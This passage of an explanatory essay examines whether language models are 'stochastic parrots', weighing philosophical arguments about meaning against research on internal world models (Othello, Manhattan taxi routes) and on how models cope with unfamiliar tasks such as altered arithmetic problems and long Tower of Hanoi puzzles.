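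In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. "Stochastic" means that the repetition follows learned probabilities and need not be word for word, so a model that writes a new sentence is not a counterexample. Bender also said that the phrase does not insult a language model, "because it's just a description".

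A base model does train only on text, but that does not establish that it has no picture of the world, or that its output is true only "by chance", as Bender said in the same interview. She is right that next-token training does not optimise for truth, but a model that correctly answers thousands of unfamiliar exam questions is not doing so by chance in the ordinary sense.

Models that handle images raise a further problem for the critique. The 2020 definition requires a link between words and something outside language, such as a photograph. Bender and Koller called training on text with pictures "an exciting avenue of research", and accepted that a learner could get meaning that way to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. In the 2024 interview, Bender did not deny that a model can contain some mapping between text and images, but warned that people will overestimate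 it because they do so much of the interpreting themselves. Her warning is reasonable, but it treats understanding as a matter of degree, which the critique's phrase "without any reference to meaning" does not allow.

In March 2026 Margaret Mitchell, another of the four authors, published a post saying that AI is not a stochastic parrot. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, a newsletter essay by a sympathetic critic, recommends the post and notes that there is more to it than the headline. Mitchell still applies the phrase to language models, but not to the larger systems that companies build around them. She also defends the phrase as a guard against treating machines as human. Bender would probably object to the headline for another reason, since *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) says that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies.

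Her February 2026 lecture still summarises the form-only argument using GPT-3 as the example. GPT-3 was trained only on text, unlike today's chatbots.

### Can words get their meaning some other way?

Even for a base model, the argument depends on disputed ideas about meaning, and several writers have challenged it on that ground.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the definition in step 1. They argue that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, which is how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts and what one can infer from it. "Unless", "prime" and "unicorn" don't pick out any object a child could look at, yet people understand them. Someone who can explain why 7 is prime and 9 is not, and can use the idea in a proof, understands "prime". If a language model's internal states relate to one another in the right way, the model has this part of meaning and could have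 learned it from text.

The best answer is that the relations between words don't fully determine what the words mean. A learner could read that the heart is on the left, that most people write with the right hand and that English runs from left to right, yet have left and right swapped throughout its picture of the world. Every sentence would still fit, so a learner with no body and no pictures could draw every correct inference about left and right without knowing which side is which. Something similar may apply to colours and tastes. But this gap hardly affects words such as "unless" or "prime", and a great deal of intellectual work consists of drawing inferences.

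People sometimes support the conceptual view by citing Helen Keller, who acquired concepts without sight or hearing. In her 2026 lecture, Bender calls the comparison with language models dehumanising because it likens disabled people to something that is not a person. The comparison also fails as evidence, because Keller had touch and a teacher who spelled words into her hand while she felt the things they named.

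Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that reference matters but question whether a speaker must have had contact with a thing to refer to it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he had learned it in a community where some people can tell the difference. A language model also gets its words from such a community. People wrote the strings in its training data while talking about elms, so those strings already refer to elms, and the model may inherit that reference. By the same reasoning, O's "coconut" could refer to coconuts because A's did.

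Repeating a word is not enough to inherit its reference, though. A pet parrot that squawks "elm" also learned the sound from an English speaker, and nobody thinks it is talking about trees. Unlike the parrot, Putnam meant to use the word as other people do, and it is unclear whether a language model has any such intention. Even if it does, a speaker can borrow a word's reference while knowing very little about the thing it names, as Putnam did with elms. So this reply may show that a model's words are about things, but it doesn't show that the model can work out what a speaker wants to convey, which is what Bender and Koller mean by understanding.

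Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors a network uses to represent words, which are long lists of numbers, could be about anything in the world. They call this the vector grounding problem. Their solution resembles the way biologists explain functions. The heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. In the same way, an internal state of a network could have the function of tracking some fact if training preserved the state because it tracked that fact. Training on human preferences can do this when people prefer true answers, since the answers are then judged against the world and not only against other text. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that adding images or a body is either necessary or sufficient for grounding.

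This reply is weaker when the grader is unreliable. If people reward answers that merely sound right, training will favour internal states that track what people like to hear. This is much less of a problem when a program checks a calculation. Of the three replies, this one matters most for current models, and it can hold even if Bender and Koller are right. They thought that records of conversations marked for success could contain information about meaning, and human rankings of a model's answers are fairly close to that.

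### The claims people make with the phrase

People now use "stochastic parrot" for many claims besides the one about reference. They differ in what, if anything, could show them to be false:

| What "just a stochastic parrot" can mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model only tracks which words tend to follow which | Internal states that represent more than word sequences |
| Its skill is a surface pattern that breaks when conditions change | Reliable performance on altered and unfamiliar tasks |
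| It does not reason | The specific operations that the critic regards as reasoning |
| It cannot revise its beliefs, because its weights are fixed | Correct use of new evidence, if the critic accepts changes outside the weights |
| It has no goals | Steady pursuit of an aim, if the critic accepts aims that came from training |
| It cannot answer for what it says | A change in who takes responsibility |
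| It has no inner life | No result on any task |

The claims about word sequences and surface patterns are plainly empirical. Bender and colleagues did not hold the cruder one, about word sequences. They contrast older models, which usually predict each word from the five or fewer words before it, with newer ones that use far longer passages. But their phrase "haphazardly stitching together" describes the older models better, which may be why so many readers took it as the cruder claim.

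Claims that language models lack reasoning, beliefs or goals are empirical only if the critic specifies what would count as having them. For example, if a critic says reasoning requires going back over a first attempt, we can test whether a model does this, and DeepSeek's model began to do so during training. But critics who call anything a machine does a mere simulation of reasoning have not said what real reasoning would add.

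Bender and colleagues emphasise responsibility because synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. They are right to worry about this, but responsibility is a matter of social standing. A law that made companies liable for their models' statements would make someone accountable without changing the models. A model could also solve every problem we gave it and still lack the standing to make promises or give testimony.

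No exam result could refute the claim about inner life either. In the 2024 interview, Bender said that the phrase does mean a language model has no inner life, and that this is true. It may be true, but it gives us no reason to expect a model to score poorly on any test. Arguments about the phrase are also hard to settle because it has several meanings. Opponents refute the claim about word sequences and conclude that the whole critique has failed, while defenders can drop the claim that models are brittle and still hold one that no test could refute.

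### From "does not understand" to "cannot do the task"

Bender and colleagues write that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This claim is meant to connect a lack of understanding with a limit on ability, but the paper gives no way to tell in advance which tasks can be approached this way. No evidence can therefore count against the claim, because whenever a model succeeds, we can conclude that the task needed only form.

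Bender and Koller consider translation as a possible counterexample to their conclusion that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. Researchers had built systems that learned to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no matched sentences. Bender and Koller write that if these systems ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. This position is consistent, but most people would have put translation near the top of any list of tasks that need understanding. If translation doesn't require it, we can infer little about what a machine will be unable to do from the fact that it lacks understanding.

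Cybernetic Forests argues that expert criticism of language models never depended on the models being useless, and that concerns about waste, hidden labour and accountability remain when the models work. It seems right about those concerns, but they would remain even if the models could do every task, so they are not evidence that the models will fail at any.

To supply the missing step, a critic would have to name a task beforehand and explain why training cannot provide what it requires. The octopus paper gives one sound example, in which O, the octopus, has never seen a coconut and so could not pick one out from a row of objects. A model trained only on text couldn't either. The remedy is fairly clear, since captioned pictures and a camera would provide what is missing.

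The umbrella conversation suggests a harder task. To tell whether the friend's "yes" was also advice, a listener has to judge what the friend had in mind, often from things nobody wrote down. Researchers could give people and language models the same information about a speaker and compare their guesses about what the speaker meant. A model could pass or fail this test of understanding in Bender and Koller's sense.

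## Is there more inside a language model than surface word statistics?

Many people who call a language model a stochastic parrot mean that its behaviour depends only on which words tend to occur together in its training text. This is a claim about how the network works, and it does not depend on how "understanding" is defined. Researchers have tested it by examining what networks compute and by giving them tasks in which familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer.

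The crudest version of the claim is that the model looks up the text so far in a giant table and reads off what usually came next. This cannot be right, because the table would have no entry for most of the sentences that users type. Suppose that only ten next tokens would make sense at each point in a text. There are then 10²⁰ sensible passages of twenty tokens, or about one sentence. The main training stage of Olmo 3 used about 5.5 trillion tokens, so its text contained at most 5.5 trillion such passages, or one in every 18 million of the sensible ones.

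If a table didn't contain the whole passage, it could fall back on the last few words, as older language models did. But it would then ignore everything earlier, including the question when the answer is long. A modern network must therefore store something more general than passages. It could still store only a mass of shallow correlations that don't reflect what produced the text, and this version of the claim is worth testing.

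### A board inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, investigated this question with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "D3, C5". Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The training data did not specify that there was a board, that C4 is next to C5, or that discs change colour.

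Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that began at C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was still only 0.02%.

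They then looked for the board inside the network. As Othello-GPT reads a game, each of its eight layers produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations, for the next layer to work on. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. A probe is a separate, much smaller network that learns to predict some fact from them. Here the method had four steps:

1. Run a game through Othello-GPT and record the activations after a given move.
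2. Use an ordinary program to work out what the board really looks like at that moment.
3. Train the probe to predict from the activations whether each square is empty, black or white.
4. Test the probe on activations that it has not seen.

The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% when applied to an untrained network, so training had evidently put information about the board into the activations. A simpler, linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, always had an error of at least 20%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. A later paper about the same network, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), reported a linear form, so a failed probe may only mean that researchers looked for the wrong thing.

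A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it, and a powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to see whether the network's next move would change.

Suppose black is to move, with a black disc on E4, a white disc on D4 and nothing on C4. Black can play C4, because that traps the white disc. If D4 were black, C4 would trap nothing on that side, and it would be illegal unless it trapped discs in some other direction. To make the network treat D4 as black, the researchers adjusted its activations x in small steps:

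x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the board that the probe reads, B′ is the board with D4 changed, L measures the mismatch between them, and α sets the size of the step. The update resembles a training step, except that it changes the activations instead of the weights. The researchers repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also use unedited activations from earlier moves and can undo the change. The network then finished its calculation and predicted the next move.

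In 1,000 test positions, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. After the edit, the average was 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone. The list of moves was the same before and after the edit, so statistics about move sequences don't explain why the prediction changed in the way the rules of Othello require. No sequence of legal moves leads to the unreachable boards, so the network could not have associated such a sequence with the right answer.

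Othello-GPT is a tiny model of a simple game, though, and its training data were ideal. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. But they too had trained the models on Othello games. So predicting the next token can produce a working internal model of a simple domain, but these results are far from showing that a chatbot has such a model of medicine or the economy.

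### Instructions for languages nobody speaks

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on ordinary text in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages in which the correct output would be very unlikely based only on the statistics of real text. The models received the rules but no examples. The five models were GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama (which served as the base model), and Qwen with and without its reasoning mode, which the study counts as two. Each produced 50 outputs for every rule.

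One family of tasks used rare pairs of letters. In the first condition, the models wrote an ordinary English story. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for ordinary English. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models simply repeat unusual material from the prompt, the second and third conditions should give similar results. In GPT-4o's median story, rare pairs made up 0% of the letter pairs in the first condition, 0.2% in the second and 57% in the third. OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern. Llama used slightly more rare pairs when told to write in the language than when it only saw the list, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

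In another family of instructions, the models had to put a second, irrelevant verb with the ending "-qw" beside each main verb. Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings, so this goes against a strong pattern. When the researchers added that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning and feel random, the pairs became less similar in every model, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

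The hardest tasks required translation between two invented systems. In one task, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the ending changes the meaning. The models had to apply about fifteen such rules together, and every model came closer to the answer than random strings did. In a harder version, which used mostly digits and punctuation, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen in reasoning mode sometimes matched the answer key exactly, and its median similarity score was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

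Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether a table with a fallback could have done this. They used a program that finds the longest match to a prompt in several very large collections of training text and predicts the token that most often followed it. Only one of twelve versions of the translation prompts produced a token from the correct answer, and that token was out of order.

The study argues only that some outputs require an explanation beyond surface patterns. It makes no claim about reasoning or human-like understanding. Because it measures only outputs, it can't show whether a failing model lacked the rule or had it but couldn't apply it. The prompts for the story conditions also differed in more than the instruction being tested.

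The evidence is weakest for Llama, which is the closest of the models to the pure next-token predictors that Bender and Koller wrote about. Zimmerman and colleagues still think their results count against the parrot claim for base models, but the case is much stronger for models with further training. They also accept that everything the models did could be called pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough, but a critic who argues this has given up the claim about surface statistics.

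### A shared workspace

Researchers have begun to look for general-purpose representations inside commercial models. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's model Claude has such representations and that they form a global workspace. The term comes from neuroscience, where it means a small set of contents that many parts of the brain can use at once, while most other processing stays inaccessible to them.

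Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, it measures how each internal activation affects later output, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call the resulting representations the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. If the model had learned only separate associations between strings of words, there would be no reason for it to use the same internal state to recall all three.

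When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally, wrote grammatically and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". Like the Othello edit, this intervention is evidence that the model uses these representations. The result also partly supports the critics, because if Claude can converse fluently without the J-space, its fluency is weak evidence that it is using the J-space's more flexible processing. This is close to Bender's warning about reading too much into fluent text.

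Anthropic was studying its own model, and outside checks are still limited. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the report's authors, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and its author says the result doesn't settle whether Claude has experiences.

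### Street maps with impossible streets

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper first shows that a model can nearly always make legal moves without having a world model. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random has no representation of the board, but more than 99% of its moves will be legal because columns are rarely full.

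They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes through a city end at the same corner, the same onward routes are open, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both, which the researchers call compression. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between real intersections in Manhattan, one using only shortest routes and another using routes that wandered at random.

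| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Compression score | 10% | 50% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced at random | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

The replacement turns were always legal and always left a route to the destination, so a driver who knew the city would cope. The first network had learned to produce excellent routes, but it often failed to recover from a single unexpected turn.

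Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that each network's directions implied. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They then added random mistakes to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map reconstructed from these looked much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional mistakes in using a correct map.

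Their tests also complicate the Othello result, because a network can apparently play unreliably even when probes can read the board from its activations. The network trained on random games did well, and it played almost perfectly even when the researchers forced it into unexpected moves. A second network from the original Othello study, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, failed as soon as they did this, although Li and colleagues' probes could read more than 90% of the squares.

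Full-size language models had similar trouble with a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every example that gave enough clues to fix the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further statements were allowed, and its compression score was only 0.21 out of 1. GPT-4 is an old model without later reasoning training, so this result may no longer hold for the best systems.

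In 2025 Vafa and three co-authors reported a related failure in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the law that best described its answers was not Newton's. Astronomers also predicted the planets' positions for centuries without Newton's law, which makes this result less surprising. But the law also applies to falling apples and tides, which a network that has only learned to continue orbits cannot predict.

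### How a model can have a good map and still get lost

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined whether the taxi network trained on random routes gives bad directions because its internal map is wrong or because it has a good map but mistakes the taxi's location. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to move the taxi, in effect, to another intersection. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the right turn for the new intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

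So this network had a good map and used it, but had trouble keeping track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space too small to keep them apart, so the activations for one intersection partly resemble those for others. Usually the signal for the true position is still the strongest. It weakens when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, a situation that made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. The signal for a wrong intersection can then be stronger, and the network chooses a turn that would be legal there. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

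This overturns only part of the 2024 conclusion. Even with the stronger signal, the compression score rose from 0.52 to just 0.69. The good map belongs to the network trained on random routes. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections to the same standard, so the original conclusion that this network has a poor map still seems right.

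Next-token training helps to explain both failures. The loss rewards a network only for improving its predictions on the training data. If every training ride follows a shortest route, the network gains little from learning streets that such routes avoid. Confusing two corners that allow the same turns also adds little to the loss. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network places such corners close together. This helps, because many mistakes about position then still lead to a legal turn. But the mistake matters later if a route can continue in a way from one corner that it can't from the other. A small change to the task can expose an error that ordinary tests would almost never catch.

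In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue mathematically that next-token training mainly pulls together the internal states of histories that share the same next token. In their small street networks, histories that differed in the next step but met again a step later had internal states no more alike than random pairs. Training the model to predict several tokens ahead brought these states closer but also encouraged shortcuts. After seeing only the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, a toy model strengthened a nonexistent link from A to D because both C and D led to E.

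Akarsh Kumar and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the standard training method may produce disorderly representations. They compared small networks that drew the same picture. Some had evolved as people picked out images they liked, and in these a single weight could control a meaningful feature, such as a skull's mouth. Others had been trained in the standard way to copy the finished picture, and changing one of their weights tended to distort the image in ways that made no sense. The researchers call this second kind of representation fractured and entangled. The comparison shows that networks with identical output can be organised very differently inside, but these were tiny image networks, and it is still a conjecture that large language models have the same defect.

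The taxi experiments give some reason to think that better training can repair much of this. Among networks of the same size trained on the same random routes, Beckmann and colleagues found that one that also learned to predict its own next internal state encoded the streets more accurately, at 95% against 82%. They expect that more training examples in which the taxi is far from its destination after many turns would also help. Researchers can generate these examples because they have a correct map of Manhattan, but nobody has an equivalent map for most of the subjects that people write about.

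## How well do models handle tasks unlike their training data?

The taxi networks gave good directions only on rides that resembled their training rides. Researchers could show this because they had generated all the training rides themselves and could compare new rides with them. Outsiders can't make that comparison for a commercial chatbot, so it is hard to check the critics' claim that a model's skill drops when a task is unlike its training data.

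### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers often report that a model solved a task "zero-shot". This can mean just that the prompt contained no worked examples or, more strictly, that the training data also contained nothing close to the task. A chatbot that translates a sentence into French without examples does so zero-shot only in the looser sense, because its training text was full of French and of translations from it.

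Only strict zero-shot success is good evidence of generalisation, and it is hard to establish. Companies rarely publish their training data. Even when they do, someone has to decide which training examples are too close to a test question. A search easily finds exact copies of the question, but it can miss a paraphrase, a translation or the same question with different numbers. Two problems can also have the same structure but no words in common. Seating guests so that no enemies share a table is mathematically the same problem as timetabling exams so that no student has two at once.

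Contamination occurs when test questions or near copies of them are in a model's training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible sign of it in results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school pupils. People scored higher on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, but the models scored lower. The 2024 exams had been online for longer, so they were more likely to be in the training data. However, the comparison covers only two years, and an exam that is easier for people may not be easier for a model.

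### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) investigated how far success described as zero-shot depends on the training data. They studied ten versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and 24 models that generate pictures from text. These models had trained on public collections of captioned pictures, so the researchers could count how often each of 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth", appeared there. They searched the captions for the words, ran an image-tagging program over the pictures, and counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the picture contained the concept.

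For CLIP, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency f:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(f)

Suppose that a model recognises a concept 50% of the time after seeing 1,000 pictures of it, and that each tenfold increase in pictures adds ten percentage points. The model then needs 10,000 pictures to reach 60%, 100,000 to reach 70% and a million to reach 80%, so moving from 50% to 80% takes 1,000 times as many pictures. The quality scores of the picture generators followed the same pattern.

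Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on frequent concepts only because the training set contains pictures very similar to the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Its overall performance changed drastically, but a concept's frequency in the training data still predicted how well the model handled it. The pattern also appeared when they trained on entirely artificial pictures and captions. They concluded that the ability people had called zero-shot came largely from exposure to the concepts in training.

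The line must flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and it describes averages over many concepts. It also implies that the first examples of a concept help the most, since going from 10 pictures to 100 raises accuracy as much as going from one million to ten million. But most concepts are rare in every web collection the researchers examined, so collecting more of the web mostly adds pictures of things the model already recognises well.

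A model that has seen few tench, a kind of fish, will be bad at recognising them, because nobody can work out what a tench looks like by reasoning. Such failures may therefore tell us little about how well a model reasons. The prompt for an arithmetic problem or a puzzle, however, can contain everything needed to solve it. If a model still fails when the question looks unfamiliar, missing knowledge is a weak explanation.

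### Changing the names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates whose names and numbers could vary. They then generated 50 new questions from each template, all requiring the same steps as the original, and gave them to 25 models with eight worked examples in every prompt.

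Models' scores varied when the names and numbers in the questions changed, which should hardly matter if a model has learned the method. Across 50 sets of 100 variants, the gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the variants, as would be expected if the training data had included the original questions. GPT-4o's score dropped negligibly on the variants.

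The largest drops in accuracy, up to 65%, came from adding a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a problem might ask how many loaves a baker sold if he sold 14 in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, and three of the afternoon loaves had seeds. Someone who understands the question ignores the seeds, but a model that has learned to use every number in a problem may subtract three. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that current models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

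The evidence from changing names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the models. With only 100 original questions, three lucky answers change a score by three percentage points, and the 50 variants of a question are not 50 independent tests. After allowing for both problems, the paper found a statistically significant change in only 8 models. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Allowing for this difference removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

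A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with such a small sample. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions, which could suggest contamination but isn't strong evidence of it, because larger numbers would lower every model's score. The re-evaluation didn't include OpenAI's models or the irrelevant clauses, so it doesn't affect the most striking result.

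Newer tests suggest that distractions are now much less of a problem for strong models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 problems but added distracting material, made them longer, and changed their wording and format. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did far worse when the prompt contained distractions. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format well.

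*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems disguised in 13 ways. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell by 3% on average and those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8%. Models with freely downloadable weights did much worse, and some, including Qwen3, fell to 0% when the text was scrambled or encoded visually. All the models handled substitutions of meaning fairly well. The paper attributes the failures to overfitting, meaning that the models' reasoning had become tied to the usual layout of text. That is a weakness, but a model that can't read a scrambled question may still be able to do the mathematics.

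Some changes to a problem can still make the best models fail. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) altered problems from a mathematics competition by renaming variables, moving the same mathematics to another subject, or exploiting conventions that an expert would know. It gives examples in which leading models then did worse. Because these examples were selected, they show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

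Having a program do the arithmetic doesn't solve the problem either. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared ordinary written reasoning on the GSM-Symbolic variants with methods that let a model write and run programs. The least robust method was one that handed the arithmetic to a program. Today's models make few arithmetic mistakes on problems this simple, so the program has little to correct. If the model misreads the question, the program carries out the wrong calculation.

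### Making the puzzle longer

Another way to test models on unfamiliar tasks is to keep a problem's rules and increase its size. Shojaee and colleagues did this with four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

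Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of varying size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens and making 25 attempts at each size. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on the hardest puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below the token limit. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

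*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes critics' objection that the test demanded more text than the models could produce. This is right for the largest puzzles. If a move takes ten tokens, 64,000 tokens allow 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. But the collapse began at eight disks, which need only 255 moves, so a lack of tokens doesn't explain why it began there.

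The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat also had no solution, so failing them doesn't show a weakness in the model. But Claude failed even the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models asked for a short program to print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks did so with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. These models evidently knew the method but failed when they had to write out the long list of moves. The paper describes this testing as preliminary. The result is also weak evidence of generalisation, because programming courses have taught the Tower of Hanoi for decades and a model can recall the program.

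Small mistakes add up quickly in a long list. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and the moves are independent, it completes L moves without error with probability pᴸ:

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

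The first of these imaginary models is equally skilled at every puzzle size, yet its success rate falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. Models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised answer would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, matching the curve expected if small errors accumulate. The same explanation fitted the results of a task in which models followed a supplied procedure for finding the largest sum in a list.

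Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again found sharp collapses, often of more than 50 percentage points. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that abrupt failure indicates brittle shortcuts. But the formula behind the table above, which also appears in their paper, predicts an abrupt fall even without shortcuts. Their better evidence is that improvement on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others, and that longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

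Accumulating errors don't fully explain the original study's results either. Claude wrote the 31 moves for five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, but in River Crossing it went wrong after about four moves. The *Comment* says that each Hanoi move follows mechanically from the last, whereas other puzzles require a search among alternatives. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, which would be a version of the frequency effect. Either explanation could be true, because the experiment doesn't test them separately.

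*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that the models wrote less on harder puzzles because they recognised they couldn't finish and reduced their effort. This too is an interpretation, but it makes the behaviour easier to understand than a fundamental limit on thinking would.

Engineers can keep errors from accumulating by adding a system that checks the model's output. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested such a system on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, and the system made no errors. This is good evidence that length alone does not prevent such systems from completing a task. The test provides little evidence about whether they could work out an unfamiliar puzzle, because the developers already knew the procedure.

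### Finding the shortest rule

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues tried to avoid human puzzles in *SuperARC*, a test published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. The test is based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Finding a short program means finding the pattern in the data, and a good pattern also predicts what comes next. Hector Zenil, who led the work, said in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that compression is "basically the history of science", since a scientific law replaces many observations with a short rule.

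In the main test, models receive 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and must give a formula that reproduces each exactly. Take the sequence 010010001. A model could copy it, list the positions of the ones (second, fifth and ninth), or state a rule, which is that each one comes after one more zero than the last. The score rewards rules far more than the other answers:

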